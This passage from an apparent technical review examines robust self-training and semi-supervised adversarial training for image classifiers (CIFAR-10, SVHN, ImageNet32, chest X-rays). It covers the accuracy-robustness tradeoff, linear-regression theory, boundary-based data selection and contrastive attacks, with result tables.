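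The training loss is another difference, because in UAT++ a meaningless label misdirects both the attack and the student. However, Gowal and colleagues used plain adversarial training with the same kind of margin attack on the 500K set selected by Carmon and colleagues, and their network scored about six points higher under strong attacks than UAT++ with 80m@500K did under MultiTargeted. That kind of loss evidently works with 500,000 mined images when they come from this selection.

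That leaves the images themselves as the most likely cause, though probably not because 80m@500K contained more images of the wrong class. The keyword check should have made such images rarer there than in the 500K set, which had many images mislabeled as frogs or deer. Also, in Carmon and colleagues' mixing experiment, even a pool of random images did not lower the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

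The difference may come from image style. Carmon and colleagues' selection network had learned to separate CIFAR-10 images from the rest of Tiny Images. Drawings, logos and cluttered scenes are presumably more common in the rest of the collection than in CIFAR-10, so this network would probably reject a drawing of a frog. Uesato and colleagues used a ten-class network that had not been trained to make this distinction. It could accept the drawing if it gave "frog" a probability above 50%, and in classes with few candidates, nearly every accepted image ended up in the largest set. A network trained for at least 180 passes over such images could become good at recognizing drawings and worse at recognizing photographs. Nobody has counted the drawings in either set, so this explanation is a guess.

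In an appendix, Carmon and colleagues compared their own network with the UAT++ networks trained on 200,000 images, but they did not compare these two sets. They listed differences in the loss, network size, batch size and selection of images, and concluded that they could not tell which loss was better. Neither group trained on the other's images. Running RST on 80m@500K and UAT++ on the 500K set would show whether the images or the training caused the problem. Uesato and colleagues also reported only one result for each set, with no range across runs, so an unlucky or badly tuned run could explain part of the drop.

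### Teaching the network that an image has no class

All these methods give irrelevant images a class they don't belong to. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) instead proposes out-of-distribution augmented training (OAT). OAT gives every irrelevant image the same label, which assigns equal probability to all the classes (10% each on CIFAR-10).

Half of every batch comes from the labeled set and half from the irrelevant images. An attack alters both halves to raise the loss for their labels, and the network then trains on

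$$\tfrac12\, L(\bar x_t,\, y) \;+\; \tfrac{a}{2}\, L(\bar x_o,\, u)$$

where x̄ₜ is an attacked labeled image, x̄ₒ is an attacked irrelevant image, u is the uniform label, and a sets the weight of the irrelevant half. There is no teacher and there are no pseudo-labels. The same procedure works for ordinary training if one leaves out the attack.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a church a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. If a teacher had labeled the church a truck, the classification loss would be 0.09, and training would make the network slightly more confident. With the uniform label, the loss is 4.15, and it can fall to a minimum of 2.30 if the network gives all ten classes the same probability. To reach that minimum, the network must stop using features the church shares with trucks, such as straight edges or large windows, as evidence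 for "truck". The attack makes this harder by searching for small changes to the image that push the prediction back towards some class.

This treatment is suitable only for irrelevant images. A uniform label on a drawing of a truck would teach the network to ignore features it needs to recognize trucks. It could also cause the collapse to uniform predictions that Uesato and colleagues saw with moving targets. Training on true labels at the same time, as OAT does, may not prevent this collapse, because Uesato and colleagues did that too.

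OAT and robust self-training therefore need opposite kinds of images. Carmon and colleagues' selection network could in principle supply both, since it ranks images by how likely they are to belong to each of the ten classes or to an eleventh class for images that fit none of them. The images ranked highest for each of the ten classes would get pseudo-labels, and those most confidently assigned to the eleventh would get uniform labels. Images in between would be the hardest to place, such as the false frogs and deer, which look enough like a class to pass the filter.

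## Does robust self-training undo the loss of standard accuracy?

Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy when the unlabeled images were similar enough to the test images. Carmon and colleagues' RST student had a standard accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for the published TRADES network, but it was still 6.3 points below its teacher's 96.0%. Whether more unlabeled data could close this gap depends on why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

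### A loss that appears only on new images

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and standard accuracy conflict for one fairly simple kind of data. For example, suppose that one kind of object always has a brightness of 100 and another has 110, and that an attacker can change the brightness by up to 8. A threshold at 105 classifies every unaltered image correctly, but the attacker can move either kind of object across it. No classifier can resist the attack on both kinds, even with more training data, because an altered image with a brightness of 105 could show either one.

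Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doubted that this explains the loss on photographs. The perturbations are usually too small for people to notice, so they should not change a photograph's correct label. A classifier that always gives the correct label would then be both accurate and robust.

Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training generalizes worse from a limited number of images, even to unaltered ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one both classified 100% of their unaltered training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one also resisted the attack on all of them. These results suggest that the network is not too simple to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The two networks differed in standard accuracy only on test images, where the ordinary one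 scored 95.2% and the adversarially trained one 87.3%.

### The staircase

To show that limited data alone can cause such a loss, they constructed a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Nearly every input is a whole number, and the rest are slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is always the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase, but a straight line also fits the whole-number inputs exactly.

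The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training favors the curve that bends least. Suppose the staircase has ten steps, from 0 to 9, but the training examples cover only 0 to 4. Ordinary training fits a straight line through them, and this line is also correct from 5 to 9. Robust training also requires the curve to give 4 for inputs just beside 4, so the curve has to flatten there. If it must be exactly flat just above 4, the continuation that bends least stays at 4. Its predictions for 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

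Every output used in training was correct, and some spline in the family matches the true staircase. The robust model still did worse on unaltered inputs because fitting the small flat sections changed the curve's direction far from them. Poor optimization can't be the cause, since the training problem is convex and training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

In simulations with few examples, robust training had higher error than ordinary training on unaltered inputs. The difference shrank with more examples, and robust training eventually had the lower error. By then the examples covered every step, and requiring flatness helped the model predict the rare inputs beside each one.

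Adversarial training does not always lower standard accuracy, even with little data. When the researchers made the correct output constant, so that the robust answer was also the simplest, robust training did better than standard training at every sample size. It also slightly improved accuracy on MNIST. Robust training hurts accuracy in the staircase problem because the robust answer is more complicated than one that is good enough for ordinary inputs.

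Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, some as small as 1,250 images. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. They extrapolated that enough data would close the gap, but they only tested perturbation sizes from 1/255 to 4/255, so the extrapolation is less secure for the usual size of 8/255.

### How a correct example can make the fit worse

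Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, moved to linear regression, where they could calculate exactly when the harm occurs. One of their examples has three inputs and three weights. If we choose true weights of (1, 0, 1) for illustration, the correct output is the first input plus the third.

The only labeled example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and ordinary training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). The attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This never changes the correct output, because the 1 added to the first coordinate cancels the 1 subtracted from the third. Robust training therefore also fits the altered example (1, 1, 0) with output 1.

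The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest solution splits this total evenly, giving (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. The effect on the error depends on how large the inputs usually are. If the average square of the first input is 1 and that of the second is 9, and the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

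In general, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the true first and second weights, with a positive sum, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of those inputs. Adding the altered example raises the standard error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) \;>\; \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

With the numbers above, this is 9 > 3. The error rises because the preference for small weights treats all inputs alike, while the test error depends more on some inputs than on others. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that if all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same average square, adding correct examples never raises the error.

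Unlabeled data can correct the mismatch, because the average square of each input can be estimated without labels. Robust self-training uses this information indirectly, by selecting, among the student weights that fit the altered example, those whose predictions on the unlabeled data are closest to the teacher's. Changing the second weight would alter these predictions much more than changing the first, so nearly all of the change goes into the first.

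| Fit | Weights | Average squared error on unaltered inputs | Change in output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (the teacher) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Robust training on labeled data | (½, ½, 1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

The student is robust and also more accurate than its teacher. This also happens on the staircase, where the teacher's straight line gives the right pseudo-labels at 5 to 9, and the student fits steps there instead of staying at 4. In the 2019 simulations, 1,000 unlabeled points were enough to bring the student's error on unaltered inputs close to that of ordinary training, and its robust error was lower than with either ordinary or robust training alone.

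### The theorem for linear regression

The 2020 paper proves that this works for every problem of its kind. The student solves

$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[(x^\top\theta_{\text{teacher}} - x^\top\theta)^2\big]$$

and must satisfy two conditions exactly. It has to fit all the labeled examples, and its output must not change under any permitted alteration of any input, labeled or unlabeled. The theorem then states that

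$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}}) \le L_{\text{std}}(\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}}) = L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}})$$

where L_std is the average squared error on unaltered inputs and L_rob is the average under the worst permitted alteration. In other words, the student is at least as accurate as its teacher, and an attack does it no additional harm.

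The proof is geometric. Both conditions are linear and the true weights satisfy them, so the permitted weights form a flat surface that contains the true weights. The student is the point on that surface nearest to the teacher, with distance measured by the average squared difference in predictions. By Pythagoras, the teacher's error equals the student's error plus the squared distance between teacher and student. In the example, the teacher's error of 1.0 is the student's error of 0.1 plus a squared distance of 0.9.

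The guarantee rests on strong assumptions: the true relationship is linear, the labels contain no noise, and no permitted alteration changes the correct output. The student also needs enough unlabeled inputs from the test distribution that it effectively knows the whole distribution. The teacher can be any set of weights that fits the labeled data, but the guarantee is only relative to that teacher, so the student can still be inaccurate if the teacher is.

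### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the idea with the 500K set, training the student both with TRADES and with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The robust accuracies are for a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, labeled images only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
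| RST with the same kind of adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, labeled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| RST with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial training, labeled images only | 93.6% | 45.1% |

(The paper prints 84.0% for the standard accuracy of TRADES, but Carmon and colleagues give 84.9% for the same network.)

RST improved both standard and robust accuracy, with either the plain adversarial loss or the TRADES loss. With plain adversarial training, standard accuracy rose by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.9-point gap between the robust and ordinary networks. The gains in robust accuracy are probably smaller than they look. The 55.4% for TRADES was measured under a stronger attack than the 63.1% for RST, and Carmon and colleagues measured 55.8% and 56.6% for TRADES under two 20-step attacks. The plain adversarial network is also an early one, and later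 networks trained without extra images did better.

RST improved standard accuracy most with small labeled sets, where adversarial training had reduced it most. The gain was about three times as large, in percentage points, as with large labeled sets. For small perturbations, RST was more accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training at every sample size.

The researchers also tested RST against an attacker who rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to about 10% of their size. Robust training against this attack doesn't lower standard accuracy. The network reached 94.6% with ordinary training, 95.0% with robust training and 95.8% with RST. RST also raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. Training on the standard classifier's labels evidently does not cancel the benefits of robust training when there are any.

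### Where the theorem's conclusion fails

Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that the CIFAR-10 results mirror their theorem, but the theorem compares the student with its teacher, while the experiments compare RST with robust training on labeled images alone. RST clearly does better in the experiments' comparison. It falls short in the theorem's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the student is less accurate than its teacher.

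The theorem's other conclusion, that an attack does no additional harm, is even less accurate. The 40-step attack of Carmon and colleagues raises the student's error from 10.3% to 37.5%. In the theorem, the student's predictions do not change under attack, but the real student's predictions change on more than a quarter of the test images, so at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

In easier settings, students matched or beat their teachers. On SVHN at 4/255, the student's standard accuracy was half a percentage point higher than its teacher's. Carmon and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, students were slightly more accurate than their teachers when those teachers had very few labels. The student's accuracy seems to reach a limit near 90% with this training method, well below that of a teacher with 96.0%.

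Wrong pseudo-labels can't explain much of the gap, because an ordinary student trained on the same images and pseudo-labels was slightly more accurate than the teacher.

### More data or a larger network?

Adding images recovered part of the lost standard accuracy, which directly supports the finite-data explanation. The cleanest comparison is between networks of the same size. The WRN-28-10 of Carmon and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 84.5% when trained with early stopping on only the labeled images. Adding the 500K set raised this by 5.2 points to 89.7%, closing a little under half of the gap to the teacher. The gain was only 3.9 points over the labeled-only version that used RST's own settings and overfitted, which had 85.8%.

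It is harder to say whether more images would recover the rest of the lost accuracy. The theorem assumes unlimited data from the test distribution, but the 500K set is finite and includes images that show none of the ten classes. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the tradeoff seen in practice was due to insufficient samples, but in 2020 they left open whether enough unlabeled data could remove it completely.

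Recent robust models have reduced the loss but not removed it, and the *VanillaBench* comparison found it especially large on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with a shortage of data, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many labeled images per class as CIFAR-10. However, its classes are harder to tell apart, and the models improved in data, networks and training methods at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

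Capacity may still have limited the student, even though it had not limited networks trained on 50,000 images. A network that fits 50,000 attacked images may have memorized them, so the fit does not show that the network can represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on every photograph. The network of Uesato and colleagues was apparently too small for its training set once they had added the mined images, and Carmon and colleagues suspected that larger networks might be crucial for benefiting from more data.

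### Training methods or a true conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attributed the loss of standard accuracy to the training methods. They found that images from different classes are not close together in real image datasets. They used this to prove that a classifier whose output changes only slowly around each image could be both accurate and robust on these datasets. In their view, existing methods either fail to produce such classifiers or generalize too poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalization.

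This result is good evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these datasets. But training may not be able to find such a classifier from the available images. In the staircase problem, a perfect solution exists and optimization works perfectly, yet robust training still needs more data. The explanations based on training methods and on limited data overlap, because a better method might need fewer images.

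Raghunathan and colleagues traced the loss of standard accuracy in the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Tsipras and colleagues to training that had not converged. The loss disappeared with different initial weights. On CIFAR-10, however, Carmon and colleagues expected only a modest gain from training the student for longer.

The choice of loss also affects the size of the gap. RST with plain adversarial training was 2.1 points more accurate on unaltered images than RST with TRADES, but 4.6 points less robust. Interpolated adversarial training, which also trains on blends of images, reached 93.6% without any extra images, but its robust accuracy was much lower. In the linear theorem, the true weights satisfy every condition, so there is no tradeoff. A real network's predictions are never perfectly stable, so part of the 6.3-point gap probably comes from setting β, the weight on stability,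 as high as 6.

None of this rules out a true conflict between accuracy and robustness at 8/255. The argument that people can be both accurate and robust assumes that the attack never changes what an image shows. This is plausible for large photographs, but some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize even before an attack, and a change of 8/255 to every pixel value might make a few of them ambiguous. Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robust networks learn different features from ordinary networks, and that the robust networks' features tend to match human perception better. If some of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from patterns that an attacker can erase, a robust network can't rely on those patterns, however many images it trains on.

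Raghunathan and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Min, Chen and Karbasi of simple models in which more data eventually closes the gap in standard accuracy if the perturbations are small. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. Perturbation size also mattered in the experiments, where RST removed the loss on CIFAR-10 for small perturbations but not at 8/255. However, a shortage of images could produce the same pattern, because larger perturbations require more data even when standard accuracy and robustness don't conflict. In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the perturbation size.

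## Can fewer images suffice, and does the method work beyond CIFAR-10 and SVHN?

More images might still help, but adversarial training on them takes a lot of computation. The RST student of Carmon and colleagues took 112 processor-hours to train because each update included ten attack steps. Their noise-based student, trained without an attack, took 80 processor-hours for four times as many updates. However, certifying its accuracy took another 38 processor-hours, while running the 40-step attack on the RST student took only two.

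Using a smaller pool of unlabeled images saves time only if the student needs fewer updates, because the batches stay the same size. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, measured how the size of the pool affects training on CIFAR-10, counting 50,000 processed images as one pass. Robust accuracy peaked after about 75 passes with no extra images, 100 with 50,000 images from the 500K set, and 185 with all 500,000. If a well-chosen part of the pool were as useful as the whole, training could take about half as long.

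### Choosing images near the boundary

Ghosh and colleagues looked for images near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Small alterations easily change the predicted class of these images, and correcting those errors moves the boundary. Training on images far from the boundary adds little, because small alterations rarely change their predicted class. Attacking every image in the pool would find the nearby ones directly, but it would use up much of the computation that the selection is supposed to save.

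They used the teacher instead. It turns each unlabeled image into an embedding, the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters and finds the center of each. For every image, the program computes

$$\Delta d = d_2 - d_1$$

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest center and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. An image at distances of 2.0 and 7.0 has a gap of 5.0 and clearly belongs to one cluster. An image at distances of 4.0 and 4.1 has a gap of 0.1, so it lies almost midway between two clusters and the program selects it.

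Selecting only boundary images led to overfitting, so the program fills part of the quota with random images. When Ghosh and colleagues kept 200,000 of a million generated images for CIFAR-10, the best mix was 40% boundary images and 60% random ones. On SVHN, with a tenth of the extra images, the best share of boundary images was 60%.

They also tried choosing the images with the least confident predictions, and replacing k-means with a model that fits a Gaussian distribution to each cluster. Both methods usually beat random selection, but k-means did better. They suspected that confidence is a poor guide because neural networks tend to be overconfident. They also noticed that choosing the least confident predictions often picked noisy outliers.

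The teacher's boundary may not show where the student is vulnerable. The teacher has almost no robustness, so an attacker can push nearly any image across its boundary. A small gap probably identifies ambiguous images, which are not quite the same as images that are easy to attack.

### How much accuracy the smaller sets keep

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for perturbations of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 networks were WRN-28-10s trained with TRADES, and the extra images came from the 500K set.

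| Extra images used | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, k-means | SVHN, random | SVHN, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 49.2% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| All | 58.6% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

On SVHN, a tenth of the extra images did practically as well as all 531,000. On CIFAR-10, a selected fifth of the images provided 8.6 of the 9.4 points that the full set added, while a random fifth provided 5.0.

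The CIFAR-10 baseline of 49.2% seems low, since Gowal and colleagues reached 51.9% under similarly strong attacks with the same loss and network size. If the gain were measured from 51.9%, k-means selection would still keep almost nine tenths of it, but random selection would keep only about a third. With a fifth of the images, k-means beat random selection by 3.2 points under PGD on the WRN-28-10 but by only 0.9 points on the smaller ResNet-18.

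### Where the time saving comes from

Ghosh and colleagues reported that their methods cut total training time by a factor of three to four, which is true for generated images, where the full run was very long. With mined images, training time on one A100 processor roughly halved, from 28.5 hours to 14.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.4 to 3.9 on SVHN.

Almost all of this saving comes from ending training earlier, which is also possible with the full set. The table compares CIFAR-10 runs with mined images. The run that stopped early takes half as long as the full run, because every pass takes the same time.

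| Extra images | Learning-rate schedule | Passes | Hours | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by k-means | Stepwise | 100 | 14.8 | 57.8% |
| All 500,000 | Stepwise | 100 | 14.3 | 57.6% |
| All 500,000 | Stepwise | 200 | 28.5 | 58.6% |
| All 500,000 | Cosine | 200 | About 28.5 | 59.8% |

Stopping the full run at 100 passes takes slightly less time than training on a selected fifth of the images, and the accuracy differs by only 0.2 points, too little to count as an advantage for selection. The best full run, which used a cosine schedule to lower the learning rate gradually instead of in steps, was 2.0 points more robust than the run on the selected subset.

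Ghosh and colleagues argue that early stopping doesn't work well for the full set, partly because the run with the cosine schedule had reached only 50.4% after 100 passes. But that schedule was planned for 200 passes, so the learning rate was still high at that point. A schedule planned to end at 100 passes might do much better.

Saving storage is a weak reason to select a subset of images at this scale. Half a million 32-by-32-pixel images take up only about 1.5 gigabytes, and selecting from the pool requires having all of it first. Selection would matter more if the pool were much larger or the images were full-size photographs.

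The same labeling step works on generated images, and there the case for selection is stronger. Ghosh and colleagues generated a million CIFAR-10-like images with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and labeled them with their teacher. Training on a fifth of these, chosen by k-means, gave 57.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.9% for the full set stopped at the same point. They also fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce boundary images directly, so they needed to generate only 200,000. This cut the total time, including generation, from 61.0 hours to 15.7, but robust accuracy under PGD fell from 61.8% to 60.2%. Most of the time saved again came from training for 100 passes instead of 400.

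### Are boundary images mislabeled more often?

Choosing images near the boundary reverses the usual practice in semi-supervised learning. Chen and colleagues explain that many methods give an unlabeled image more influence when the model's prediction is more confident. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately include images that the teacher classifies with low confidence, which it presumably mislabels more often.

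The distance rule also doesn't distinguish an ambiguous truck from an image that shows none of the ten classes. A photograph of a church might lie 9.0 from the "truck" center and 9.1 from the "ship" center. That gap of 0.1 is as small as an ambiguous truck's, so the program would select the church too. The 500K set contains perhaps 25,000 to 50,000 images outside the ten classes, and many of them could be selected as boundary images.

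Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many of the selected images had wrong pseudo-labels. They did repeat the SVHN experiment with true labels, and robust accuracy under PGD hardly changed:

| Extra SVHN images | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, chosen by k-means | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| 10%, chosen by k-means | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 20%, chosen by k-means | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| All | 86.0% | 86.4% |

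But SVHN teachers make few mistakes. The teacher of Carmon and colleagues mislabeled 1.6% of the extra images. If this one did the same, and all its mistakes fell in the 10% subset, only 16% of the subset would be mislabeled. Uesato and colleagues had seen little effect at error rates of that size.

CIFAR-10 would be a harder test, but the 500K set has no true labels. If 40% of the 100,000 selected images came from near the boundary, as in the best run with generated images, the irrelevant images and the teacher's roughly 20,000 mistakes could make up most of that group. They probably didn't, because the selected subset worked much better than a random one. But the error rate near the boundary could still be several times the average without anyone having noticed.

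An experiment with a weaker teacher gives some indirect evidence. Ghosh and colleagues used a tenth of the 500K set and replaced their ordinary teacher, which had 90.5% standard accuracy, with CLIP, which had 86.8%. The student's robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 58.2% to 57.4%. With the same CLIP teacher but just 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the student reached only 40.5%. The teacher's accuracy had not changed, so the loss must have come from having fewer labeled images to train on.

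### Attacking fewer images

Another way to save time is to keep all the images but attack only some of them. If each image takes ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the training update, attacking a quarter of each batch would reduce the average from 11 computations per image to 3.5, not counting the computation needed to choose which images to attack.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses distorted copies of each image to judge how stable the network's predictions are around it, then attacks only the 20 to 30% of images in each batch that seem least stable. Robust accuracy was close to that of full adversarial training on MNIST and higher than that of full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet-200.

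Choosing the images well is difficult. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) notes that earlier selection rules depend on pretrained models or uncertainty estimates that can be unreliable, especially early in training. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to discard training images permanently, which saved time but lowered accuracy and robustness. If robust self-training attacked only some images without discarding the rest, the student could still learn the class of every pseudo-labeled image.

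### A stronger attack on the same images

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, tried to get more robustness from each image by changing the attack. Their method, WSCAT, is based on the idea that a network relies partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that small alterations can erase. An ordinary attack only needs to disturb enough of these features to change the prediction. For example, suppose color and size both happen to predict which digit an image shows. If the attack changes only the color, the network can keep relying on size and never has to learn the digit's shape.

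WSCAT therefore searches for an altered image x′ that changes the prediction and also looks unlike the rest of its class to the network:

$$\max_{x'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big) + \kappa\, \ell_{\text{con}}(x', x)$$

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(x', x) = -\frac{1}{|N_x|}\sum_{x_p \in N_x} \log \frac{e^{s(z', z_p)}}{\sum_{n} e^{s(z', z_n)}}$$

The divergence is the same as in TRADES, and κ weights the new term. z′ is the embedding of the altered image, zₚ and zₙ are embeddings of unaltered images in the batch, and s measures how similar two embeddings are. Nₓ contains the images that the student currently assigns to the same class as x. The sum over n runs over the whole batch.

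Suppose the batch has one image from the same class and one from a different class. If their similarities to x′ are 2 and 0, the new term is about 0.13. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 1.5, the term rises to about 1.31. The attack searches for alterations that raise the term in this way, and the student then learns to undo their effect.

WSCAT is called "weakly supervised" because the student's own predictions determine Nₓ, but it still trains on pseudo-labels. These come from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method that trains a network to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's past weights. WSCAT is therefore a form of robust self-training with a different attack and a better teacher.

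### CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet

Zhang, Wu and Yang tested WSCAT with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100, treating the remaining training images as unlabeled. They also used ImageNet32-100, a set of images from 100 ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 labeled and 116,100 unlabeled images. All the networks were WRN-28-10s. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three random choices of labeled images. PUAT, another semi-supervised method, trains the classifier together with a network that generates adversarial examples.

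| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labeled images only | 25.4% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| RST | 42.9% | 16.6% | 3.7% |
| PUAT | 44.5% | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| WSCAT with an ordinary teacher | 48.0% | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| WSCAT with Mean Teacher | 52.2% | 21.9% | 7.3% |

Adding pseudo-labeled images through RST improved robustness by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on ImageNet32-100, compared with training on the labeled images alone. WSCAT gained more on each dataset and was also more accurate than RST on unaltered images, with 80.9% against 73.2% on CIFAR-10.

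Much of WSCAT's lead over RST comes from its better teacher. Replacing the ordinary teacher with Mean Teacher provided a little under half of the lead on CIFAR-10, 60% on CIFAR-100 and about three quarters on ImageNet32-100. This is further evidence that label quality matters most when labels are scarce and there are many classes. Zhang, Wu and Yang did not test RST with Mean Teacher's labels, which might have achieved much of the same gain without a new attack.

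Using the student's current predictions to define each class had a smaller effect. A simpler version, which compares the altered image only with its own original, scored 51.2% on CIFAR-10, one point less than full WSCAT. On ImageNet32-100, the difference was within the variation between runs. WSCAT's lead over RST on CIFAR-10 was 12.4 points under PGD and 9.3 under AutoAttack.

The new attack takes almost no extra time because the program computes the comparison within each batch. One pass over CIFAR-10 took 5 minutes 15 seconds with WSCAT and 5 minutes 14 seconds with RST. These times don't include training the Mean Teacher.

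Even the best network on ImageNet32-100 is far from practical robustness, since an attacker could fool it on more than 92% of the test images. Mean Teacher, which had no robustness, had a standard accuracy of only 45.5%, so the small images are hard to classify even without an attack. These experiments also don't test whether the method works with images collected from the web, because the unlabeled images came from the same datasets as the labeled ones and all belonged to the right classes.

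### Chest X-rays

Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays, with 852 labeled images from the COVIDGR dataset, half of them from patients with COVID-19. The unlabeled images came from CoronaHack, a separate collection of 5,910 X-rays. The students were ResNet-18s. The perturbation size was 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make it about three times the usual 8/255.

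| Unlabeled X-rays used | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | 53% |
| 10%, chosen by k-means | 56% |
| 20%, chosen by k-means | 57% |
| All | 58% |

Ghosh and colleagues took these results to confirm that their selection method works on medical images, but the evidence is very weak. The test set had only about 170 X-rays, so the three-point advantage of k-means over random selection comes from about five images and is smaller than the sampling error of nearly four points. None of these networks is much better than a classifier that gives every X-ray the same label, which would be right about half the time under any attack. Ghosh and colleagues also reported no result without the unlabeled X-rays, so we can't tell whether those X-rays improved robustness.

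### Full-size photographs and other tasks

There is little evidence about larger photographs. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Zhang, Wu and Yang trained on ImageNet at its usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives each image 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training on ImageNet probably needs more data too, since Rice and colleagues found severe robust overfitting there. But each attack step takes far more computation on a large image, and ImageNet already has over a million labeled images. An unlabeled pool ten times the size of the labeled set, the ratio in the CIFAR-10 experiments, would require an extremely large amount of computation unless selecting fewer images or using faster attacks worked at that scale.

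These two studies also tested only classification. The procedure doesn't require classes, and it worked on the staircase problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, but those simulations had only one input variable.

Tasks such as object detection would raise a new problem. If the teacher overlooks a pedestrian, the pseudo-label marks that area as background, and the student learns to keep overlooking the pedestrian under attack. Carmon and colleagues noted that self-training had helped adapt models to images from a new source, citing an object detector as one example. They suggested that it might help with other changes in the data too, but adapting to a new source is easier in one respect, because nobody is choosing the images to make the model fail.
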